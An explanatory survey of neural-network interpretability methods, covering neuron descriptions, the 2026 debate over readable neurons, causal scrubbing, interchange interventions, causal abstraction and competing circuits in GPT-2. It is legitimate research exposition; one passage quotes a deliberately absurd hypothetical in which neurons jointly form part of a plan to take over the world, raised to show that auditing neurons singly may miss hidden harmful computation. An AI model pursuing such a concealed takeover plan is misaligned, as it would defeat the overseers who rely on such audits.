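The writing test guards against a different mistake. A description based on a neuron's top passages may describe something that merely accompanies the real trigger in ordinary text. Text written from that description would probably activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

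### Why a trigger does not reveal a use

All three tests concern when the neuron fires. Even in the simulation test, the predicted activation passes through the neuron's real output weights, so the network itself determines the effects of that activation. A description can therefore score perfectly even if it leaves out what the neuron contributes.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from brains. A cell that fires only for long, rope-like shapes might help an animal avoid snakes or grasp branches, and its responses to shapes would be the same in both cases. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein made the general argument in a 2023 paper whose subtitle begins "On why neuronal responses are not sufficient". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa cite it in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, where they discuss what it means for a brain to represent something.

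Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, interpreted these output vectors directly. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron adds "John", although it seems to do two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

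Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons at different depths.

Knowing a component's output vector is not enough to establish its full function, because a later component may use "John" to answer a question, to suppress a repeated name, or not at all. Tigges and colleagues therefore trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They then group the neuron's firings into modes according to these connections, so two firings share a mode if the neuron plays the same role in the network, even when the texts look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, but some had several distinct roles.

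### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether most neurons have a describable function. Early studies found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features, and studied those features instead.

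In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. His essay reports a preliminary audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this kind of model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

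The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shape. This description usefully applies to images that nobody used to propose it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

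Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing in language models to "recursive generalization", the essay's term for a neuron acquiring related uses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons seemed mixed because the analysis tool examined only the text before each firing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool didn't show that the next word in many of those passages was "boat".

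Some of the excitement over the essay came from comparing the 90% with an earlier figure. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But that project studied GPT-2 XL with weaker tools and a different criterion, and the newsletter thezvi cautions that the two percentages are not directly comparable. In a new and more comparable check of GPT-2 XL, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. That figure depends much more on who decides what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is only about 4 percentage points either way.

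IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the copy suppression paper, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, has one job if its training history counts as a link between "iy" and "do it yourself", but it may have two if the strings themselves must have something in common.

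Cammarata concedes much of this, writing that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and that readers should treat it as a rough guide. Cammarata thinks it matters more why the uses share a neuron. A researcher can discover a link between them if they share it because the network treats them as similar, but not if the combination is arbitrary.

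Nanda also doubts that describing neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection would hold even if all of the 90% had only one meaning. Head 10.7 is a milder example, because it has one main role across the training text but almost a quarter of its measured effect lies outside that role.

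Shone and Dunlap avoid some of the argument about definitions by counting what neurons add, not what triggers them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is strong evidence against arbitrary mixing on the output side, but it doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can add one concept at a time and still fire in contexts that no short description covers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them individually, but no single neuron's description explains how the model recalls the fact.

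In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers then used such neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour, choosing them by both what makes them fire and what they contribute. As detectors, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Detection depends on what makes a neuron fire and steering on its output, so the two results bear on different parts of a claim about what a neuron does.

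The number of neurons a complete explanation would need is a separate issue. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, so circuits built from neurons need not be larger. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, studied how this number changes with scale by measuring how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token, using the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as the limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may well have neurons that are easier to describe individually, but each prediction involves many more of them.

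### Parameter decomposition

Heads and neurons are parts of a network's designed architecture, and the computations the network learns may not map neatly onto them. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts within the weights and uses ablation to select them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

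The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ + remainder

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes to one direction in its output, u_c. The sum may contain more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations that share the same neurons. A matrix can be split in countless ways, so training has to favour useful splits. Braun and colleagues train the subcomponents so that as few as possible matter on any given input and each matters on as few inputs as possible.

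A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token position, giving it a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m from g to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact, and if g is 0, the method may remove it wholly or partly. The loss penalises KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

The predictions must stay the same for every permitted combination of removals, which is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If subcomponent A adds 2 to a logit and B subtracts 2 from it, removing both changes nothing, so a single joint ablation would suggest that neither matters. The stricter test counts both as important because removing either one alone changes the prediction. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, so the method uses random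 combinations and adversarial ones found by gradient ascent to change the predictions as much as possible.

This defines necessity much better than a single ablation does, but the OR gate is still a problem. If either of two subcomponents is enough for the right answer, the rule lets either one count as important and the other as unimportant. The results also depend on how the training loss measures simplicity, and Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that their choice is the best.

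The causal importances show which subcomponents the model needs on a particular input, but not what the directions u_c and v_c stand for, so somebody still has to interpret them. Braun and colleagues do this partly by examining the text on which each subcomponent is active, and this evidence has the same weakness as it does for neurons. They also trace how subcomponents affect one another on particular prompts, which gives some evidence of use. In the attention layers, they found specialised subcomponents that span several heads, which studying one head at a time would have split up. Finally, they tested their interpretation of the subcomponents involved in predicting emoticons by using it to rewrite that part of the model's weights by hand, and the model's behaviour changed as they had predicted.

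## Testing a claimed function by swapping internal values

Braun and colleagues' hand edit was a strong test because they had predicted its result. Researchers can test many claims about a component's function this way without editing weights, by copying the component's value from one run of the network into another. The base is the input to the run that receives the value, and the donor is the input to the run that supplies it. An ablation tests only whether the answer gets worse. With a swap, the claimed function determines which donors should change the answer, and to what, so researchers can predict the result for every pair of inputs before running any of them.

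Swapping values distinguishes two neurons in the XOR networks that had identical ablation scores. Neuron h2 in network A computes AND, while neuron h1 in network B computes "a and not b". With (0,1) as the base in network A, y = h1 − 2·h2 = 1. The donor (1,1) supplies an h2 of 1, which lowers y to −1 and flips the answer from 1 to 0. The other three donors supply 0, so the answer stays 1. In network B, with (0,0) as the base, only the donor (1,0) flips the answer. The table gives each network's answer after the swap.

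| Neuron | Function | Base | Donor (0,0) | Donor (0,1) | Donor (1,0) | Donor (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: h2 | AND | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: h1 | a and not b | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: h2 | AND | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: h3 | Copy a | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows come from network C. Zero or mean ablation of either neuron caused a mistake only on (1,1), but a single swap from (1,0) distinguishes the two neurons.

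The result of a swap also depends on the base. With (0,0) as the base in network A, no donor changes the answer, because y is then either 0 or −2 and both count as 0. To predict this, a researcher needs both the claim that h2 computes AND and an account of how the rest of the network uses h2. Researchers usually solve this by writing down the whole proposed algorithm and running the same swap on it.

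### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers who test functional claims often call such a swap an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. They compare its outcome with what the claim predicts. For network A, the proposed algorithm could be "answer 1 if at least one input is 1 and it is not the case that both are". The matching swap takes "at least one" from the base and "both" from the donor. The score is:

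interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs where network and algorithm agree after matching swaps) / (all pairs tested)

Network A matches this algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and donor, so the accuracy is 100%. A rival claim is that h2 copies a and the rest of the network checks whether this differs from b. If so, the answer after a swap should be 1 whenever the donor's a differs from the base's b. The network's answer matches this prediction on only 9 of the 16 pairs, or 56%.

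These percentages need a baseline. The correct algorithm predicts a changed answer on only 5 of the 16 pairs, so a neuron with no effect on the output would match its predictions on the other 11 and score 69%, which is higher than the rival claim's 56%. A researcher should therefore report how often the algorithm predicts a change, or give a separate score for the pairs where it does.

### Causal abstraction

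Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the general theory behind this score. It uses two maps. The first, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

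τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

Checking that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs covers only the case where nobody intervenes. In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm also has its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. The obvious algorithm computes one variable for each pair, then compares the two. They present a hand-built network that fits this algorithm. For the first pair, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), just as h1 and h2 do in network B, and the objects are the same when the two neurons have equal values. The two neurons together represent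 whether the objects are the same, so the researcher has to swap both at once.

In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely line up with separate sets of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no such sets in a network that had learned hierarchical equality. They could find the variables only after rotating the activation space so that its axes no longer lined up with single neurons. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to look for directions along which swaps produce the predicted answers. The method can find variables that are spread over many neurons, but it optimises the same score that later serves as evidence for the claim.

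### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a complementary test that needs no search. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, look for swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, and then carry out as many of them as possible at the same time. Suppose part of a network supposedly checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Its activation on the list 5, 6, 7 should then be interchangeable with its activation on 8, 0, 4. The procedure is:

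1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of the parts that matter, the feature of the input that each one represents, and how the features combine.
2. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
3. Work backwards from the output. For each part in the diagram, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on that part's feature. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with a new draw each time.
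4. Give everything outside the diagram its activations from unrelated random inputs.
5. Run the network on this patchwork, measure the loss against the reference's correct answer, and average over many references.

The result is a percentage:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The shuffled loss comes from randomly pairing the network's outputs with the wrong inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one. Like the necessity and sufficiency scores, this score can go above 100% or below zero.

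Chan and colleagues resample rather than using zeros or means because they want to test the claim that a part carries no relevant information about this particular input.

### Results on a bracket classifier

One test case was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. On random strings, its accuracy was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003, compared with 61% and 4.30 after shuffling.

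In the informal account the team had already worked out, the network applies two tests that together determine whether a string's brackets are balanced. The count test requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The horizon test requires that, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 supposedly deliver the count test's result to the output, and head 2.1 delivers the horizon test's.

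| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Second row, plus how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Second row, plus 2.1 combining a separate check at every position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
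| Fourth row, with a better formula for what head 0.0 measures | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The broad account did well, and the detailed one did less well. We would expect this of a roughly correct account, because each added detail permits more swaps on which the account could fail.

The first two rows show that an incomplete hypothesis can still score high. The first hypothesis leaves out something the heads do, yet it recovers 88% of the loss. Chan and colleagues say they could not have known from this result alone that anything was missing. Scrubbing lowers the score of a wrong hypothesis only slightly when the claimed feature is strongly correlated with the true one, as the two versions of the count test are.

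A score can also depend little on the claim being tested. The third row adds a claim about head 0.0. When Chan and colleagues gave that head's output random values in those pathways, the hypothesis still recovered 84%, so only about 4 of the 88 percentage points depend on what the head contributes there.

### Where the standard account of induction fell short

The second case was more surprising to anyone who had learned the standard description of induction heads. When a passage begins with "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps a model predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" holds a record that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from the current token, finds the matching record, attends to "ley" and copies it.

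Chan and colleagues tested this in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used only prompts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. When they ran the two induction heads on unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. In the table, 100% means that a hypothesis accounts for all of this 0.053 increase. The first three columns of figures come from scrubbing the induction heads' inputs one at a time: the query, the key, and the value (the content the heads copy).

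| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that with a description of three of the heads, for the query only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
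| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered 35%. Its weakest part was the query, which depends on much more than the current token. The heads probably match on several tokens at once, such as " D" and "urs" in the example. The standard account also omits some first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token.

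The 91% in the fourth row comes from running four heads without scrubbing them, so it is weak evidence about what they do. The next row makes a much more specific claim, that three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token, and this lowers the figure by only 5 points. The results are consistent with induction heads doing induction, but the textbook description of how they find the match explains only about a third of their benefit in this small model. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the standard account, they guessed the figure roughly right, so they seem to have known that their description was a simplification.

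### False hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

A vague hypothesis can easily pass scrubbing. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no internal swaps, so it recovers 100%. Scrubbing could also never refute the claim that h2 in network A stores both inputs in full, because the only permitted donor for any input is the same input. If someone added that the network's answer is the XOR of the inputs stored in h2, an interchange intervention would refute the combined claim. Copying h2 from (0,1) into (0,0) should then give 1, but the network still answers 0.

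Errors can also cancel out. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to a logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the induction head correctly predicts the total of 10, even though it omits the inhibitory head and the other components.

Chan and colleagues saw something similar with the bracket classifier. They made the fourth hypothesis in the bracket table more specific by drawing the terms that make up head 2.1's input from separate strings, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. Some strings that pass the horizon test at a position still carry a signal there that they are unbalanced. The hypothesis did not describe this signal, and mixing terms from several strings diluted it. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

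In their most extreme example, scrubbing makes a model score as if it had knowledge it lacks. The model is asked for one bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds it scores 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it scores 10 or −20, and "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't unscramble the number should guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which scores 0.25 per round on average. The false hypothesis is that the model knows the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces each hard input with a random one that has the same answer under the hypothesis, and half of these are easy inputs on which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model is therefore right in half of the hard rounds and declines in the rest. It averages about 2.6 per round, ten times what the real model can average.

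Chan and colleagues propose letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If a legitimate addition changes the score considerably, the hypothesis fails. In the logit example, the opponent would add the inhibitory head, and the total would drop from 10 to 7. Chan and colleagues had no general solution for cases where the proposer and the opponent divide up the network in incompatible ways.

### Searched directions and dormant pathways

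A swap that changes the answer as predicted can still do so by an unusual route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs its input. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit h₃ carries the signal. Unit h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected, because its weight in the output is zero. Unit h₂ is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Now let v be the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, scaled to length one, and swap only the part of the activation that lies along v:

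h(new) = h(base) + (v·h(donor) − v·h(base)) v

With 1 as the base and 5 as the donor, h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap would also give 5 if the network stored x along v. But the two inputs differ along v only because of the disconnected unit, and the swap used that difference to activate the dormant unit.

MLPs can have many such directions. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the IOI task to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched one MLP between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, and then the residual stream at the same depth. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP. The figures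 give the average percentage by which each swap lowered the logit difference.

| Swapped part | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(The null-space part is the part that a weight matrix further on turns into zero.)

Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly helped the model keep its original answer, while swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. A large effect from a small part and none from the whole suggests a dormant pathway. The last row shows the results of a direct check, which removes the disconnected part of the direction. This shouldn't matter if the direction is genuine, but in the MLP it eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept almost all of its effect, as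 did another direction that Makelov and colleagues derived from the Name Movers' attention without optimising the model's answers.

The choice of score affects how serious the problem looks. Only 4.2% of the swaps along the MLP direction made the wrong name more likely than the right one, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so the MLP direction would have failed under a strict accuracy score. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded score because several components often share a signal, and a component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it never changes the answer on its own.

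Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge one difficulty with the toy network. The part of h that lies along v is (x/2, x/2, 0), which contributes 2·(x/2) = x to the output. The remainder, (x/2, −x/2, x), contributes −x + x = 0. By this accounting, v accounts for the whole output. Rotating the hidden layer would make v the "real" unit and the others a disconnected and a dormant one, so the labels in the toy example depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. Treating these as separate parts of the model gives a reason to call the MLP direction an illusion, and doing so seems reasonable here because the circuit's other claims are about separate parts.

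### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations or similar linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some small networks do store information nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, for the kinds of swap that researchers use in practice. The theorem has four further assumptions:

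- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, if every input produces a unique set of internal values, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and assign it whatever values the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

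The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. The team used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI, with one variable for the order of the names. For the nonlinear map, they trained a reversible neural network, which can convert activations into new coordinates and back. With this map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. A model with random weights has no method for IOI, so the trained map must have supplied it.

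With linear maps, the algorithm's variables in the hierarchical equality task had seemed easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the third. Accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear. An untrained network scored over 80%.

Linear maps may miss information that the network stores in another form, but with unrestricted maps a researcher can find any algorithm anywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes. However, their data give some support to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear score came close to 100% only at the end of training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

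Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. On their view, a network does implement an algorithm under any such map, however contrived, because the map lets a researcher control the network's behaviour in the algorithm's terms. But a contrived map lacks explanatory value, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do on new inputs. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, the child should also manage with shapes and arrows. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on new variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

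They add that the contrived maps are hard to find, and that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with reversible networks. In fact, learning failed for only one of the three algorithms for hierarchical equality, where accuracy stayed near 50%. The nonlinear maps for the other two, and for IOI, worked very well. The appeal to new inputs is the stronger part of the reply, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not guarantee generalisation. But the new inputs have to differ in type from the training examples, since the reported accuracy was already measured on prompts held back from training. A researcher who has found an alignment by search should test it on such inputs, and should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well, the score is evidence about the map rather than about what the network learned.

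### Statistical guarantees for swap scores

All of these scores are averages over a sample of swaps, and researchers often watch a score as it accumulates and stop when it looks convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods from statistics to make such scores trustworthy as estimates. The researcher first states which inputs and which swaps the claim covers, and scores each swap between 0 and 1. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is within this distance of the measured one:

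margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 swaps, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 0.043. A measured accuracy of 0.95 therefore supports a true accuracy between about 0.91 and 0.99.

This formula does not account for stopping early, so researchers who want that option can use a confidence sequence, whose intervals are valid at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to about 0.095. A more efficient version uses the variation in the scores so far, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to reach the same conclusion. Researchers may also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original claim. If they test many candidate components and report the best, they must divide δ by the number of candidates.

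Asiaee applied the method to sets of heads from the IOI circuit, copying their activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones. Mean recovery was 0.964 for three Name Mover heads and 0.972 for a set of 13 heads. After 2,000 swaps, the simple margin was 0.070 and the efficient margin was about 0.005. With the efficient version, 110 swaps were enough to certify that the three heads recover at least 90%. The scoring rule counts any recovery above 1 as 1, so the scores don't show when a patch overshoots the clean score.

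A certificate applies only to the stated kind of swap. In another experiment, Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and made a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Asiaee measured how often the two networks gave the same answer after matching swaps. When each of the 256 neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, agreement was 0.990, and 64 swaps were enough to certify agreement of at least 0.90. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 0.689. Reporting only the first figure would make the reduced network look much more faithful than it is when more neurons are swapped.

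Asiaee states explicitly that the method estimates a score and does not establish that the score measures the right thing. The method would certify almost perfect accuracy for Sutter and colleagues' alignments between an IOI algorithm and models with random weights, and the certificate would be correct as a statement about the score.

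## When several explanations pass the same tests

A perfect score on a swap test is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would score worse. Méloux and colleagues checked this by training networks small enough that the researchers could test every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contains 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and there are about 45,500 ways to read those circuits as combinations of logic gates.

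### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

To count the circuits, the team listed every subnetwork with a path from the inputs to the output, then ran each one on XOR with the rest of the network deleted. They counted a subnetwork as a circuit if it made no errors.

They then went through each circuit layer by layer and assigned every neuron a logic gate. A gate fits if some cut-off divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s in the way the gate requires, given the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed it. When several gates fit, they followed each one, and when none did, they abandoned that reading. For example, neuron h1 in network A has values of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND. The AND reading fails at the next step because neuron h2 is also an AND, and two ANDs can't distinguish (0,0) from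 (0,1), which require different outputs. In the trained network many more choices survived, and each circuit had 535.8 readings on average.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. They took two candidate formulas for XOR and tried to match each formula's intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons. They counted a match if interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for every step. After they dropped redundant matches, 159 remained, including some for each formula.

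As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. The counts are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

Training one network on several gates at once reduced the counts. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that has to compute four functions with the same six hidden neurons has less room for spare pathways. The decline was statistically significant up to four gates but not beyond. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might lower the counts, but they are also much larger, which might raise them, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes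 handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. The first two assign the same gate to each hidden neuron and differ only in the output gate, which is "not x" in one and "y and not x" in the other, where x and y are the two neurons that feed it. Those gates differ only when x and y are both 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. If two readings count as the same whenever every neuron behaves identically on the four possible inputs, the 24 readings reduce to six. Some of the remaining differences are substantial. In half of the readings, one neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 1, while in the other half that neuron is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

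The formulas for XOR show the same inflation. The team tested 56 of them on this network, and four matched it perfectly:

1. not (a and b), and (a or b)
2. not [ (a and b) or not (a or b) ]
3. formula 2, and (a or b)
4. not [ (a and b) or not (a or b) or not (a or b) ]

Formula 2 is formula 1 with the 0s and 1s of its intermediate steps swapped. Formulas 3 and 4 repeat a check that the answer already includes. All four describe the same method, "at least one but not both". The real ambiguity is which neuron serves as "at least one", because either of two neurons in the network's first layer can.

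### Two IOI circuits with 96 connections in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a search can look for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the IOI task. Their search gives each connection between components an adjustable probability of staying in the circuit and minimises a sum of four penalties:

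loss = task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap

Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task after the circuit is removed. Overlap is high if the new circuit reuses connections from an earlier one. The answer counts as right if the model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the other name.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
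| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with everything else set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Similar searches on eight other tasks found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5 to 11%.

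Each circuit looks both sufficient and necessary. Removing A lowers accuracy even though B can do the task alone, partly because it also removes the 96 connections they share, leaving B incomplete. In addition, all other connections carry zeros when B runs alone, but when A is removed, about 30,000 others stay active and can push the output toward the wrong answer. Finally, the incompleteness penalty steers the search toward circuits whose removal is damaging, so low accuracy after removal is partly a product of the search.

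Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the backup heads in the original IOI circuit, which increase their contribution after an ablation. They argue that A and B are both active in the normal model. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for two low-overlap circuits, because running a circuit alone means ablating 96% of the model's connections. If A and B were independent pathways in the intact model, we would expect the model to keep working after losing either one, but it doesn't.

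A much smaller circuit from the same study shows why isolation can mislead. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 searches with the overlap penalty. Chen and colleagues tried every subset of those 11 and found that three connections alone get 86.7% of prompts right. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values that head 10.7 copies, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. In the isolated circuit, its queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it attends equally to every token. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head lowers John's logit more, which may be how the circuit gets the right answer. In the intact model the same head works against the right answer, so the isolated circuit probably solves the task in a way that the model does not.

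Removing any one of the three connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But the three connections form a chain, so removing one should do as much damage as removing two. Their conclusion doesn't explain why accuracy fell only when two were removed.

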